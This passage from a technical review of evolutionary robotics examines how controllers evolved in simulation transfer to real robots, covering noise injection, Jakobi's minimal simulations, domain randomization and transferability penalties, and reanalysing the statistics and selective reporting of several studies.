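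The researchers blame limbs that slipped on the real surface and conclude that their friction model was unrealistic. This fits what we would expect from exploits, since the designs with the highest simulated scores would benefit most from the simulator's errors. But with three machines, there is a one in six chance that luck alone would make the share kept fall steadily as the simulated score rises. If we count only the tetrahedron as a successful transfer, the exact interval for one success in three is about 1% to 91%, and even that interval assumes the machines are a fair sample.

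The experiment also doesn't test noise injection, because Lipson and Pollack report no machines evolved without noise. They added noise to the simulator, partly to cover the reality gap, and two machines still fell far short, but machines evolved without noise might have done even worse.

Kriegman and colleagues chose their designs more systematically. Their robots were blocks of up to eight hollow silicone cubes, arranged two by two by two. Each position could hold a cube that inflates, a passive cube or nothing, which gives $3^8 = 6{,}561$ designs. They simulated every design, so the results did not depend on chance in an evolutionary run. They then built 108, including the top 100. They describe this as ten times more designs than any other method had transferred.

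However, the researchers inflated only nine of the 108 and compared their movements with the simulation, in three trials each. Those nine are the only designs that provide evidence about behavior, since the other 99 show only that the shape transferred. The researchers had a clear rule for building the top 100 but give none for choosing the nine. Their tally lists an earlier study with 16 designs.

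The two designs with the highest simulated scores among the nine also traveled the farthest in reality. If the real ranking were unrelated to the simulated one, this would happen one time in 36, so the simulator evidently got something right. But both robots went in the opposite direction from their simulated versions. One had a single cube sticking out like a limb, which it used to push itself along in simulation but to pull itself the other way in reality. The fitness score counted distance in any direction, so it was unaffected by the reversal.

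The researchers suspected friction and tried many combinations of friction settings in the simulator. None of them made all nine designs move in the right direction, and neither did a more detailed model of each cube. If the researchers had tested only one or two designs, they might well have found a setting that fit and reported that the corrected simulator matched reality.

A program can make the choice of designs more neutral. It could sort the evolved robots into groups with similar bodies and pick one from each group, or draw robots at random. Either way, researchers need to fix the rule before anyone sees a robot move.

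### Documented and suspected omissions

Some studies report both how many controllers they produced and how many they tested on robots, so readers can allow for the ones left out. Baldassarre and colleagues did 20 runs and tested the final controller from one of them on the robots. Christensen and Dorigo did 20 runs with each of three algorithms and tested one of the 60 controllers.

Kriegman and colleagues also reported a failed transfer. A robot from their earlier work was supposed to move by changing shape, but it was heavy, its feet had too much friction, and its cubes all inflated at the same time, so it just pulsed in place. The explanation was useful for designing the later robots, which had smaller cubes and could inflate on one side only.

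Other omissions are only suspected. If researchers adjust a simulator after each failure on the robot and describe only the final version, a reader will see one simulator and one success. Each adjustment leads to another try, so the formula for at least one success applies here too. With a 20% chance each time, five tries produce at least one success 67% of the time. The final simulator may be better than the first, but the researchers can only find out by testing newly evolved controllers without further adjustment. None of the papers in the table documents hidden tries, and a reader usually has no way to detect them.

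A missing number doesn't necessarily mean that a failure went unreported. Lipson and Pollack describe their physical machines as "three to date", which suggests that they reported every machine they had built. We don't know why they chose those three designs. If they avoided designs that looked likely to slip, their results are too favorable to the simulator. If they chose purely by distance, the results may be less favorable than an average design would have given.

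Practice on the physical robot can also hide part of the gap. An article from the University of Oslo reports that a group there evolved robots that were often only half as good in reality as in simulation, and that practice improved them by 20 to 40%. A robot that starts at 50% of its simulated performance and improves by 40% reaches 70%. A paper that gave only the figure after practice would make the original transfer look better than it was. The Oslo researchers also reported the shortfall before practice.

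Other papers give a result without the number of runs behind it. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis report that fitness differed by less than 10% between simulation and reality for good walkers evolved with a transferability penalty, and by more than 100% for the best walker evolved without one. They don't say how many controllers either figure represents or what the percentages are relative to. A robot that doesn't move loses only 100% of its simulated distance, so they probably divided by the real distance. Calculated that way, the average gap for the ten simulation-only walkers was 215%, although they kept 32% of their simulated distance.

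Independent replication would expose many of these problems, because another laboratory has no reason to favor the designs that worked the first time. Francesca and Birattari knew of no robot swarm study that had included an automatic design method developed by other researchers. Most methods had appeared in only one study, by their inventors, and usually on a single task. In a doctoral thesis seven years later, Ligot (2023) still described most of this literature as "a collection of feasibility studies".

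Larger samples are possible, at least for swarms, where loading a new controller doesn't require building a new robot. *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* (Ligot and Birattari, 2022) analyzes 1,021 controllers that seven earlier studies had tested on robots, an average of 146 per study, to check whether a simulator can predict how well a controller will do in reality. The simulator used to design a controller gave less accurate predictions than simulators not used in the design, as we would expect if controllers adapt to the errors of the simulator they come from. This suggests that researchers could score every final controller in a second simulator, including those never put on a robot, and report whether the ones they tested were typical, without more robot runs.

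## Noise and minimal simulation

Jakobi and colleagues ran an early test of noise injection in the 1995 experiment that produced the right-angle turner. They evolved controllers for two tasks at three levels of simulated noise, with five runs for each combination and 30 in total. They then compared each controller's behavior in simulation with its behavior on the Khepera. The ten runs without noise are the simulation-only control.

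### The 1995 Khepera trials

One task was the obstacle avoidance described earlier. In the other, the robot started at one end of an arena 110 cm long and 70 cm wide, facing a random direction, and had to drive to a desk lamp at the far end. Its fitness was

$$F = \frac{1}{\sum_i D_i^2}$$

where $D_i$ is the distance to the lamp at step $i$, so a robot that reached the lamp quickly and stayed there scored best.

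The researchers built the simulator from measurements of a real Khepera. They recorded how its sensors and wheels responded in known conditions, fitted equations to the results, and estimated the random variation in the responses. The zero-noise runs left this variation out. The observed-noise runs drew it from a roughly bell-shaped distribution with the measured standard deviation, and the double-noise runs doubled that standard deviation.

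Each controller received two marks out of 10. The behavior mark rated how good and reliable its strategy was in repeated simulation tests. The correspondence mark rated how closely the real robot matched the simulated one.

| Task | Noise | Correspondence, five runs | Mean correspondence | Mean behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | zero | 8, 7, 5, 7, 4 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Obstacle avoidance | observed | 8, 9, 7, 9, 7 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
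| Obstacle avoidance | double | 8, 8, 5, 6, 7 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Light seeking | zero | 4, 6, 8, 4, 6 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Light seeking | observed | 8, 6, 9, 6, 10 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| Light seeking | double | 2, 6, 7, 6, 6 | 5.4 | 5.8 |

Observed noise has the best average in both tasks. The paper contains no significance test, but it prints enough scores to do one. An exact permutation test suits such small samples because it assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed. Each task has five zero-noise scores and five observed-noise scores. If noise made no difference, any five of these ten scores would be equally likely to have come from the zero-noise runs. There are 252 ways to choose five scores from ten, and the p-value is the share of these choices that give a difference between the two groups at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

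For obstacle avoidance, the zero-noise scores add up to 31 and the observed-noise scores to 40. Of the 252 choices, 32 give a difference of 9 or more, so p is about 0.13. For light seeking, the totals are 28 and 39, and 36 choices give a difference of 11 or more, so p is about 0.14. Neither task is convincing alone. To pool them, we shuffle the scores within each task and add the two differences together, which gives

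$$p = \frac{960}{252 \times 252} \approx 0.015$$

The same test of observed against double noise gives p-values of about 0.22 and 0.12 for the separate tasks and 0.022 pooled. Zero and double noise scored almost the same, with 59 and 61 points over both tasks. A cautious threshold for three comparisons is p below about 0.017 (0.05 divided by three). The pooled difference between observed and zero noise just meets this threshold, while the difference between observed and double noise narrowly misses it.

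The scoring is a bigger worry than the sample size. The experimenters scored the controllers themselves and do not mention hiding the noise level from the scorers. Two of them, Husbands and Harvey, had argued in print three years earlier that simulators need realistic noise. A small bias could produce this result. If the judges gave each observed-noise controller one point too many, correcting for it would raise the pooled p-value from 0.015 to 0.20.

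The written comments on each controller help somewhat because they describe how the robot's behaviour differed from the simulation, not just how much. Seven of the ten zero-noise controllers behaved more noisily on the robot than in simulation. Of the ten double-noise controllers, five behaved less noisily and four were less responsive. We would expect this if controllers adapt to the noise they evolve with, although the judges will have expected it too, which may have influenced their comments. Six of the ten observed-noise controllers were also "a little noisier" on the robot, so the simulated noise was probably still incomplete. The paper acknowledges that the simulation did not model the exact pattern of each sensor's noise or the differences between individual sensors.

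If noise prevents exploits, it should mainly remove the worst transfers. Four of the ten zero-noise controllers scored 5 or less for correspondence, while none of the ten observed-noise controllers scored below 6. The difference is encouraging, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.09, and the true rate of bad transfers with observed noise could still be as high as 31%.

The trials also tested noise only as an addition to a good simulator. During the project, the researchers never saw a controller whose real behavior bore no resemblance to its simulated behavior. They note that a Khepera is probably much easier to simulate than most robots, and they had trouble even with the Khepera when its infrared and light readings interfered with each other. We therefore cannot tell from these trials whether adding noise would help controllers work in reality when the simulator gets the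 robot's movements badly wrong.

### How a controller came to rely on noise

A light seeker from the double-noise runs received the lowest correspondence mark in the experiment, 2 out of 10. It had done well in simulation, with a behavior mark of 7.

Its network used two light sensors, one on each side of the robot, and each sensor drove the wheel on the opposite side. When the lamp was off to the left, the left sensor received more light, the right wheel turned faster, and the robot swung toward the lamp. But when the robot faced the lamp directly, the sensors were placed so that both caught only a little light. The network received each reading as one of a few bands, and both readings fell into the lowest, which gave the wheels no forward drive.

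In the double-noise simulator, random fluctuations sometimes pushed the readings out of the lowest band. When this happened to both sensors at once, both wheels turned and the robot moved forward. The real sensors did not fluctuate enough for this, so the real Khepera jittered from side to side, moved toward the lamp very slowly, and occasionally backed into the rear wall.

This is a simulator exploit because the simulated score depended on noise that was reliably present in the simulator but that the real robot did not have. The 1995 paper concludes that the noise level has to match the real one. But matching it requires good measurements, which are harder to get as robots and sensors become more complicated.

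### Jakobi's argument

By 1997, Jakobi had a different explanation, that controllers could rely on the extra noise because its level was the same in every trial. If the level had varied between trials, the light seeker would have stood jittering whenever the noise was low, and its average fitness would have fallen. He generalized this into an argument about what a simulator needs.

The argument starts from the fact that every simulator models only some features of the world, and models those inaccurately. Jakobi uses the term "base set" for the interactions between robot and world that the builder chooses to model. For a wheeled robot, these might include how the wheels respond to motor commands and how the infrared sensors respond to a nearby wall. The parts of the simulator that represent these interactions are its base set aspects. Its implementation aspects are the parts that it needs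 in order to run but that have no counterpart in reality. For example, if the builder doesn't know how bright a floor will look to a camera, the program must still return some number.

Jakobi calls a controller base set exclusive if it relies only on the base set aspects. If those aspects were perfectly accurate, such a controller would meet no difference between simulator and robot, so it would transfer. In practice they are somewhat wrong, so the controller must also be base set robust, meaning that it keeps working when they differ from reality. A controller that meets both conditions should do its task on the real robot.

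The random variation between trials is meant to select such controllers. Implementation aspects vary widely, while base set aspects vary by about as much as the builder thinks the model might be wrong.

The simulator should still include ordinary sensor noise during each trial, because real sensors are noisy. Jakobi also varies the level of that noise between trials, along with other quantities.

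If this is right, a simulator can be crude, but larger errors require more variation. Controllers have to cope with all that variation, and if there is too much of it, no good controller will evolve. The researcher will at least see this failure in simulation, before trying anything on a robot. The search also cannot discover useful real-world features that the builder did not think of.

The argument is hard to test. Jakobi himself describes it as a methodology rather than a single claim that an experiment could prove or disprove. If a controller fails on the robot, he can always conclude that the builder overlooked an implementation aspect or varied something too little. A more useful test is to count the attempts by builders who follow the method and see how often they get working controllers.

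### The maze and the triangle

Jakobi's first test was a memory task for the Khepera robot. The robot drives up the stem of a T-shaped maze and passes through a beam of light from the left or the right. At the junction, it must turn toward the side the light came from, so its network has to store that side after the light is gone.

Jakobi simulated the T-maze using only a model of an endless straight corridor, because a Khepera's infrared sensors reach only about 8 cm and detect nothing but straight walls almost everywhere in the maze. The simulated robot drove along one corridor for a set distance. The program then rotated it by ninety degrees and placed it in the middle of another such corridor, facing a wall, as if it had reached the junction. The whole simulator took about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers.

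This shortcut created an implementation aspect, because the simulated robot had a solid wall behind it at the junction, where the real corridor is open. Whenever a sensor pointed at that part of the wall, the program returned a high value in some trials, a low one in others and random values in the rest. It also varied the width of the corridors from 13 to 23 cm, the length of the first corridor from 40 to 60 cm, the length of the lit section, and the robot's starting angle.

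To make controllers tolerate errors in the base set, the simulation added a different fixed offset of up to 1 cm per second to the wheel speeds in each trial, so that a robot trying to drive straight would curve slightly. It also varied the range and sensitivity of the infrared sensors. Fitness was the average over ten trials of the distance covered, plus a bonus of 100 for turning the right way.

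Good networks evolved consistently within about 1,000 generations, which took around four hours on a workstation. Jakobi estimates that the equivalent evolution on a real robot would take more than 17 months, but that figure is based on 300 generations. For 1,000, it would take nearly five years.

He loaded one network onto the Khepera and ran it 60 times, 20 in each of three mazes with corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide. It turned the correct way every time. The 11 cm corridor was narrower than any in the simulator, so the network also worked outside the simulated range.

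The other test used the Sussex gantry robot, a camera on motorized rails that moves as if it were mounted on a small wheeled robot. The robot had to drive toward a white triangle on the black wall of an arena and ignore a white square next to it. Lamps above the arena flashed at different frequencies, so the brightness of the camera's image kept changing.

Jakobi used a few facts that held under almost any lighting instead of modeling the lamps. On a scale from 0 to 15, a point on the black wall gave a value from 0 to 13, and one on either white shape gave 14 or 15. How the values arose within those ranges was an implementation aspect, which varied between trials. In some trials, each camera pixel changed at random over time. In others, it changed only when the robot turned, and in the rest, all pixels pointed at the same kind of surface returned one constant value. Pixels aimed at the floor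 or ceiling could return any value, so they were useless to the network.

The gantry had a warped mirror, loose drive belts and rollers that slid instead of rolling. Rather than measure these faults precisely, Jakobi had the simulator tilt the view by a random angle in each trial, shift the corners of the shapes by up to 5 cm, and vary how sluggishly the robot responded to its motors.

Jakobi tested one network from almost 6,000 generations into the run 200 times. The robot reached the triangle in 195 trials, 98 of 100 with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with it on the left. One of the five failures happened while someone was polishing the rails and Jakobi's body blocked the lights. In three others, the robot started from the position farthest from the triangle, missed the triangle on its first turn and ran out of time.

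Both controllers performed excellently. The exact 95% interval for reliability is 94% to 100% for the maze network and about 94% to 99% for the gantry network. But each experiment put only one network on the robot, and Jakobi doesn't say how many runs it came from. Each experiment therefore counts as only one success in one try when estimating how often the method works.

Neither experiment had a condition without the remedy, though one would have been easy to add. Jakobi could have evolved networks in the same corridor model with every random quantity fixed at a middle value, or in the same arena model with a single rule for pixel brightness, and run those on the robots too.

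The closest thing to a control is earlier work on the same gantry by Harvey, Husbands and Cliff, who evolved controllers for the triangle task directly on the hardware. Those controllers were about 80% reliable in suitable lighting and failed completely under the flashing lamps. Jakobi concludes that his were significantly better than any previously evolved by other methods. The controllers were better, but this doesn't show that the simulator made the difference, because he also changed the rest of the system. He first rebuilt the original networks and evolutionary algorithm for a direct comparison, but no reliable controller evolved in "run after run". He then switched to another kind of network and another algorithm. Such failures are expected under his method when the variation is too much for the search, but he does not say how many runs he abandoned.

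Although the gantry experiment had no control condition, its result is good evidence that the remedy can work as intended. The pixel values in the simulator were largely invented, and the real ones changed constantly. The network still worked under the lamps, where one that depended on a particular pattern of brightness would very probably have failed.

### Robots with legs

Both of these robots move in simple ways. Jakobi acknowledged in 1997 that he had not yet tested the method on robots with more complicated movements, such as insect-like ones. In *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998), he tested it on an eight-legged robot about 30 cm long, with two motors driving each leg. The robot had to wander around, turn away from objects that its infrared sensors detected, and back away from anything that touched its bumpers.

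A full simulation would have to predict what happens when legs collide, when the belly drags on the ground, or when some legs push forward while others push back. A robot that is walking properly never does any of this, so Jakobi left it out, and his simulator was accurate only for good walking.

For each side of the robot, the program added up how far each leg moved horizontally and multiplied each movement by a number between 0 and 1 that was larger the lower the leg was. Suppose that two legs on one side are fairly low, with a weight of 0.8, and each pushes the body forward by 0.1 units. The other two are fairly high, with a weight of 0.2, and swing the opposite way by the same amount. The side then moves

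$$2(0.1 \times 0.8) - 2(0.1 \times 0.2) = 0.12$$

This is physically wrong, since a leg in the air cannot hold the robot back, but the error steers the search toward a sensible way to walk. The simulated robot moves fastest when it plants the pushing legs firmly and lifts the swinging legs as high as they go, because the weights then approach 1 and 0 and the speed rises to 0.2.

In a minimal simulation, the builder leaves the simulator's errors in place but arranges them so that a controller gains nothing by exploiting them. The builder must therefore know in advance what good behavior looks like. That is reasonable for walking on eight legs, but less so when the researcher hopes that evolution will find an unfamiliar solution.

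The robot also had to respond to its sensors. Jakobi fixed the sensor readings to match one of four situations (something on the left, something on the right, something touching the front, or nothing nearby) and scored how the robot moved in each, without simulating a cluttered room.

Jakobi reports "perfect transference to reality". As with the maze and the triangle, this describes only the controllers that were put on the robot, not the method's success rate. A simulation-only control would also be harder to define here. Jakobi argued for the method on the grounds that building a conventional simulator of this robot might take more work than evolving controllers on the robot itself, so there was no obvious basic simulator to compare with.

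Researchers other than the method's inventor also used it. In *Evolution of neural controllers for locomotion and obstacle avoidance*, Filliat, Kodjabachian and Meyer applied a minimal-simulation strategy to a six-legged robot. They evolved programs that grow a neural network, instead of evolving the network's connections directly, and report that the resulting controllers transferred successfully.

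### Does the kind of noise matter?

Other researchers kept the simpler approach of adding noise to a realistic simulator and tried to improve the noise or the simulator. Miglino, Lund and Nolfi also worked with the Khepera in 1995, and Jakobi cites them among those who had evolved controllers in simulation that worked on a real robot. Jakobi and colleagues describe a less successful earlier attempt, in which Nolfi, Miglino and Parisi evolved controllers in a simulator based on recorded sensor readings. These controllers transferred badly but recovered after a few more generations of evolution on the robot. Jakobi and colleagues suspect that the recordings were too sparse to capture how the sensors vary.

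Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, examined a more specific flaw, which is that simulators usually give each sensor independent noise. Meeden placed two real light sensors an inch apart, recorded both for a minute, and found that their readings could rise and fall together. The correlation was only 0.05 with a 75-watt bulb one foot away, but 0.85 with the bulb two feet away and 0.98 in a room with the shades drawn and the lights off.

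An evolving network can cancel most of the error in several sensors by averaging their readings, provided the errors are independent. Averaging does little good when the errors are shared, but the difference between two sensors then becomes more trustworthy. If the simulation models the wrong kind of error, the network might therefore evolve to combine its sensors in the wrong way.

Meeden's noise model gives sensor $n$ the reading

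$$s_n = b_n + d + i_n$$

where $b_n$ is the reading without noise, $d$ is a random error shared by the whole group of sensors, and $i_n$ is an error of that sensor alone. The usual model leaves out $d$ and makes $i_n$ larger. The experiment compared the two models at 5% and 10% total noise, with ten runs for each combination. A Khepera that stayed in one place had to turn to face a light and keep adjusting, while the experimenter's program knocked it off course every five steps. Fitness ran from 0 to 1.

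For each run, Meeden tested the best controller in simulation and on the robot. She then used it to start further evolution on the robot and tested the result. At 5% noise, fitness fell sharply at the first transfer under both noise models. The drop was somewhat larger with independent noise, but not significantly. After further evolution on the robot, the controllers from shared noise averaged 0.795 and those from independent noise 0.763, a difference significant at the 5% level. At 10% noise, the two models performed similarly throughout, with final averages of 0.770 and 0.757.

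Meeden's conclusion that the new model significantly improved transfer is stronger than the evidence supports. The only significant difference on the robot appeared after evolution had continued on the hardware, so it measures how good a starting point the simulator provided, not how well its controllers transferred. It was also one of four comparisons, from two noise levels and two points of transfer. Even if the models were equally good, four independent tests would produce at least one "significant" result 19% of the time.

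The sharp drop matters more here than the comparison between the models. The simulator included noise and each average came from ten runs, yet the controllers still lost much of their fitness when they first ran on the robot. There were no runs without noise, so we don't know whether the drop would have been worse without it. Meeden used a modified version of a freely distributed Khepera simulator, while the 1995 simulator was based on detailed measurements of the robot, which may be why noise helped more in 1995.

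Meeden also says that earlier studies, including the one from 1995, show that too much noise is better than too little. The 1995 scores do not support this, since they were almost the same with zero noise and double noise.

### Domain randomization

Reinforcement learning researchers later revived the same idea as domain randomization. At the start of each training episode, the program draws new values for quantities such as mass, friction, motor strength and sensor delay, in the hope that the real robot's values will lie within the ranges sampled. This is very close to Jakobi's variation between trials, except that users of domain randomization don't usually separate base set aspects from implementation aspects.

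Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, compared it with simpler methods on a real seven-joint robot arm. They complain that published successes often depended on a lot of unreported task-specific tuning, and that some methods had been tested only by moving controllers from one simulator to another. Their arm had to reach a point above a table, push a block to a target, or tilt a plate so that a block slid to a target.

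All the training methods started from the same basic simulator, whose arm the researchers had tuned to respond like the real one. One group of neural networks trained in this simulator unchanged, so it serves as a simulation-only control. A second group trained with domain randomization, which varied 56 quantities for reaching and 67 for pushing. A third kept the simulator's settings fixed but trained with small random forces acting on the arm and the block at every time step. The last group trained with these forces plus noise and delays in the observations.

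The table shows how often the networks, which acted only on the current observation, succeeded on the real arm. The counts are calculated from the published success rates.

| Training | Reaching (21 trials) | Pushing (21 trials) | Sliding (7 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No random variation | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Domain randomization | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| Random forces | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| Random forces and observation noise | 15 | 8 | 0 |

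In simulation, the networks trained without variation succeeded in every trial of all three tasks. Their performance dropped on the real arm by as much as any reality gap in this literature, and every kind of random variation reduced the drop for reaching and pushing. The study has no baseline of unoptimized controllers, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from exploiting simulator errors and how much from ordinary inaccuracy.

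These differences are less certain than the number of trials makes them look, because each entry apparently describes a single network. The researchers do not mention repeating the training. They also trained networks with a memory of recent observations, which gives six pairs of networks for comparing any two methods, one for each combination of task and network type. Random forces beat no variation in five pairs and tied in one. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would win all five untied pairs about 6% of the time. Domain randomization beat no variation in four pairs and tied in two, and the corresponding probability is 12.5%. These comparisons suggest that random variation helps, but the evidence is weaker than 13 successes against 4 makes it appear.

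The networks with memory generally did worse than the others, even though they could in principle have learned the real arm's behavior and adapted to it. Two more elaborate methods, which estimate the robot's properties during the trial, also generally did worse. One of these produced a pushing controller so erratic that the researchers considered it too dangerous to test fully.

If anything, the tuning favored domain randomization. Valassakis and colleagues spent several days setting its ranges and allowed themselves up to two adjustments after seeing the trained networks run on the robot. Setting the random forces took a few hours and needed no such adjustments. Domain randomization might have performed better with unlimited tuning, but each further adjustment would also have given it another try.

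Jakobi's theory does not easily explain the success of random forces. The forces changed at every time step, but their range was the same in every episode, like the doubled noise that the light seeker exploited. By his argument, the networks should have been able to rely on these forces, while varying the simulator between episodes should have been safer. The researchers suggest that random forces work because they push the simulated robot into a wide range of situations, including those the real one will meet. It may also be that controllers can rely on noise but rarely gain by doing so. The light seeker needed an unusual arrangement of sensors to profit from it, and it was only one of ten double-noise controllers in 1995.

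The sliding task shows a possible drawback of domain randomization. Without it, the block fell off the plate in every real trial, though it never fell in simulation. With it, the block never fell in the real trials, but it never reached the target either.

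## Penalizing controllers that do not transfer

Researchers who add random variation to a simulator have to guess in advance where it is wrong. With a transferability penalty, they run a few trials on the robot to find out. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux published the full account of this method in 2013, and the paper by Mouret and colleagues is a short introduction by the same three people. Better simulators had not solved the problem for them. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis later wrote that their group had built simulators on three physics libraries and found a reality gap with each.

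### How the algorithm works

The method assumes that even a flawed simulator is accurate for some controllers. It looks for good controllers among those, without testing thousands of them on the robot.

In each generation, the program runs every controller in the simulator and records its fitness and a short description of its behavior. For the four-legged robot, this description consisted of the distance the robot covered, the average height of its center, and its final heading.

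Every so often, the researchers run one controller on the physical robot and measure its simulation-to-reality disparity, which for the four-legged robot was the summed squared distance between the two paths. The program uses all the disparities measured so far to predict the disparity of an untested controller $c$:

$$\hat{D}(c) = \frac{\sum_i D(c_i)\, b(c, c_i)^{-2}}{\sum_i b(c, c_i)^{-2}}$$

Here the $c_i$ are the controllers already tested on the robot, $D(c_i)$ is the measured disparity of each, and $b(c, c_i)$ is the distance between the simulated behaviors of $c$ and $c_i$. The formula averages the measured disparities, giving the most weight to the controllers that behave most like $c$ in simulation.

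Suppose that the researchers have tested controllers P and Q and measured disparities of 100 and 900. An untested controller has a behavior at distance 1 from P's and distance 3 from Q's, so P gets a weight of 1 and Q a weight of 1/9. The predicted disparity is

$$\frac{100 \times 1 + 900 \times \frac{1}{9}}{1 + \frac{1}{9}} = 180$$

If the controller were at distance 3 from P and 1 from Q, the prediction would be 820.

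Because the formula is an average, it cannot predict a disparity outside the range already measured. A controller very different from all the tested ones is about equally far from each of them, so its predicted disparity is close to the plain average of the measured values. A controller that exploits the simulator in a new way can therefore look acceptable until someone runs a similar one on the robot.

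To make this less likely, the program also gives each controller a diversity score, which is the distance between its behavior and that of the most similar controller already tested on the robot. A high score helps a controller survive, so the population keeps spreading toward behaviors that have not been tested. The program also picks unusual controllers for the robot trials. In the walking experiment, it chose the one that differed most from the rest of the population.

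Each controller now has scores for simulated fitness, predicted disparity and diversity. The program ranks one controller above another only if the first is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one, so a fast walker with a high predicted disparity and a slower one with a low predicted disparity can both survive. At the end of the run, the researchers set a limit on predicted disparity and take the controller with the highest simulated fitness within that limit.

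Mouret and colleagues argue that predicting real fitness directly from the same robot trials is much harder than predicting the disparity, because it amounts to building a new simulator of a complicated machine from about ten trials. Recognizing an untrustworthy behavior may take only a simple rule. For example, simulated robots often bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, so a limit on body height would catch many of these cases. The argument is convincing for crude exploits like this one but less so for subtle ones, which may look normal in any short description of behavior.

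### The T-maze comparison

Koos and colleagues compared the penalty with noise on a version of Jakobi's T-maze task. The controllers were neural networks for an e-puck robot, and a simple two-dimensional simulator calculated the robot's movement without modeling forces. They ran each method ten times.

All ten controllers evolved with the penalty succeeded on the real robot, compared with three of the ten evolved with noise and three of the ten from the simulation-only control. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.003 for the difference between ten successes and three.

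The result for noise is surprising because Jakobi's T-maze network turned the right way in all 60 real trials, but that was only one network. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so noise could have helped somewhat, or even done harm, without this experiment detecting it.

The researchers also tested the controllers in many varied versions of the simulation. Those evolved with noise solved 83% of them, while those evolved with the penalty solved only 19%. The noise-evolved controllers still did worse on the robot, so robustness in simulation did not predict transfer in this comparison.

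Koos and colleagues may have varied the wrong things when they tested Jakobi's method. His papers give no general procedure for choosing what to vary or by how much, so the experimenters had to fill in missing details, and they say their choices may have hurt the method. A success rate of 83% also falls short of the reliable performance in simulation that his method requires.

They also remark that the noise method needs more simulated evaluations, and a related experiment gives some idea of how many. In *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Pinville, Koos and colleagues (2011) evolved controllers for a harder T-maze, in which a simulated robot had to remember two signals in sequence. One of their methods, which they named after Jakobi, scored each controller in ten situations, newly drawn each generation. The situations differed in maze size and in the robot's starting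 position and heading. In 12 of 20 runs, this method produced a controller that handled at least 150 of the 180 possible situations. Those 12 runs needed a median of 1.21 million evaluations to reach that level.

More computation might not have been enough, though. Doubling the budget from 1.9 to 3.8 million evaluations made no significant difference to any of the five methods in that study.

Results from the same study's second task suggest why robustness in simulation may not carry over to a real robot. A simulated robot had to carry up to four balls to a basket. Controllers from the method named after Jakobi collected a median of 2.13 balls in the situations used for evolution but only 0.74 in new ones, which had a larger arena and different starting positions. Learning to cope with the variation they met during evolution had not prepared them for a different kind. A real robot may also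 differ from the simulator in ways that nobody thought to vary. The experiment is only an analogy, however, because it involved no physical robot and its version of Jakobi's method left out his analysis of which features the simulator gets wrong.

### How much came from the robot trials

The T-maze comparison gave the penalty runs more chances to find a working controller than the noise runs, which is a more serious problem than the details of the noise. Each penalty run tested controllers on the robot until one succeeded, which took about six trials. Each noise run had only one robot trial, its final test.

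We can estimate how much this alone would help. Suppose that a researcher does several simulation-only runs, tries the final controller from each one on the robot, and stops at the first that works. If 30% of such controllers work, the chance of finding one within five tries is

$$1 - 0.7^5 = 0.83$$

and within six tries it is 0.88. Repeating this whole procedure ten times would give eight or nine successes on average, and all ten would succeed between 16% and 29% of the time. The penalty's perfect record is therefore roughly what repeated tries would produce with no penalty at all.

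The number of trials supports the same conclusion. At a success rate of 30%, a researcher would need 3.3 robot trials on average to find a working controller, fewer than the six or so needed with the penalty. The comparison isn't quite fair to the penalty, because many of its trials explored unusual behaviors and the early ones tested controllers from populations that had hardly evolved, but those trials still took up time on the robot.

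The 30% is uncertain. If the true rate is 7%, six tries will include a working controller only about a third of the time, and finding one will take about 14 tries on average. If the true rate is 65%, six tries will almost always include one, and the average is 1.5. The penalty's six trials fall well within this range, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the penalty is more or less efficient than trying one fresh controller after another.

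Repeated tries take more computation, since each one needs a new evolutionary run. The extra computation may matter little with a simulator this simple, but it would matter more with a slow one.

A stopping rule like this also favors lucky trials. A controller that succeeds only half the time has a good chance of ending the run, so measuring its reliability requires more trials afterward. The low score in varied simulations is a reason to run them, because a controller that fails in four out of five slightly different mazes may depend on conditions that happened to be right.

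In the comparison, one evolutionary run plus a handful of robot trials produced a working controller every time, while one run without robot trials usually didn't. This result is useful to someone who has a robot and needs a controller. It doesn't show that the surrogate model caused the improvement, because the researchers did not compare the penalty with a simpler method that used the same number of robot trials.

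### The four-legged robot

The walking experiment avoids the stopping problem. Each run lasted a fixed 200 generations of 40 controllers, with about ten robot trials spread through it. The researchers chose the final controller by its simulated fitness and predicted disparity, without requiring it to pass a robot trial first.

The table gives the average distance walked in ten seconds. In the second condition, the researchers added a diversity objective to the simulation-only control to check whether diversity alone could explain the penalty's benefit.

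| Method | Simulated distance (mm) | Real distance (mm) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation-only control | 1,294 | 411 | 32% |
| Control plus diversity | 1,379 | 385 | 28% |
| Transferability penalty | 906 | 848 | 94% |

The penalty reduced the distance covered in simulation by 30% but doubled the distance covered in reality, so the gap did not shrink just because the controllers were worse. Diversity without the penalty did not help.

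The penalty walkers travelled 437 mm farther in reality than the control walkers. If both groups varied equally, a t-test with ten runs per method gives a p-value of about 0.03. If the penalty walkers didn't vary at all, it would be about 0.01. So the improvement is probably not due to luck.

The control had no robot trials, though, so the earlier question applies here too. What if a researcher had used ten trials to test ten simulation-only walkers and kept the best? The published figures contain a partial answer. For any set of distances that are zero or more, the largest must be at least as great as the sum of their squares divided by their sum. The ten control walkers had a mean of 411 mm and a standard deviation of 425 mm, which gives

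$$\frac{411^2 + 0.9 \times 425^2}{411} \approx 807$$

where the 0.9 corrects for the usual way of calculating a standard deviation from ten values. The best of the ten therefore walked at least about 800 mm, close to the penalty's average of 848 mm, and it may have walked considerably farther.

This is only one set of ten walkers, and the best walker in another set might have been worse. Testing ten also takes ten evolutionary runs instead of one. Still, the result means that the penalty's advantage on this robot could be small or even negative when both methods get the same number of robot trials.

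### Other ways to use the robot

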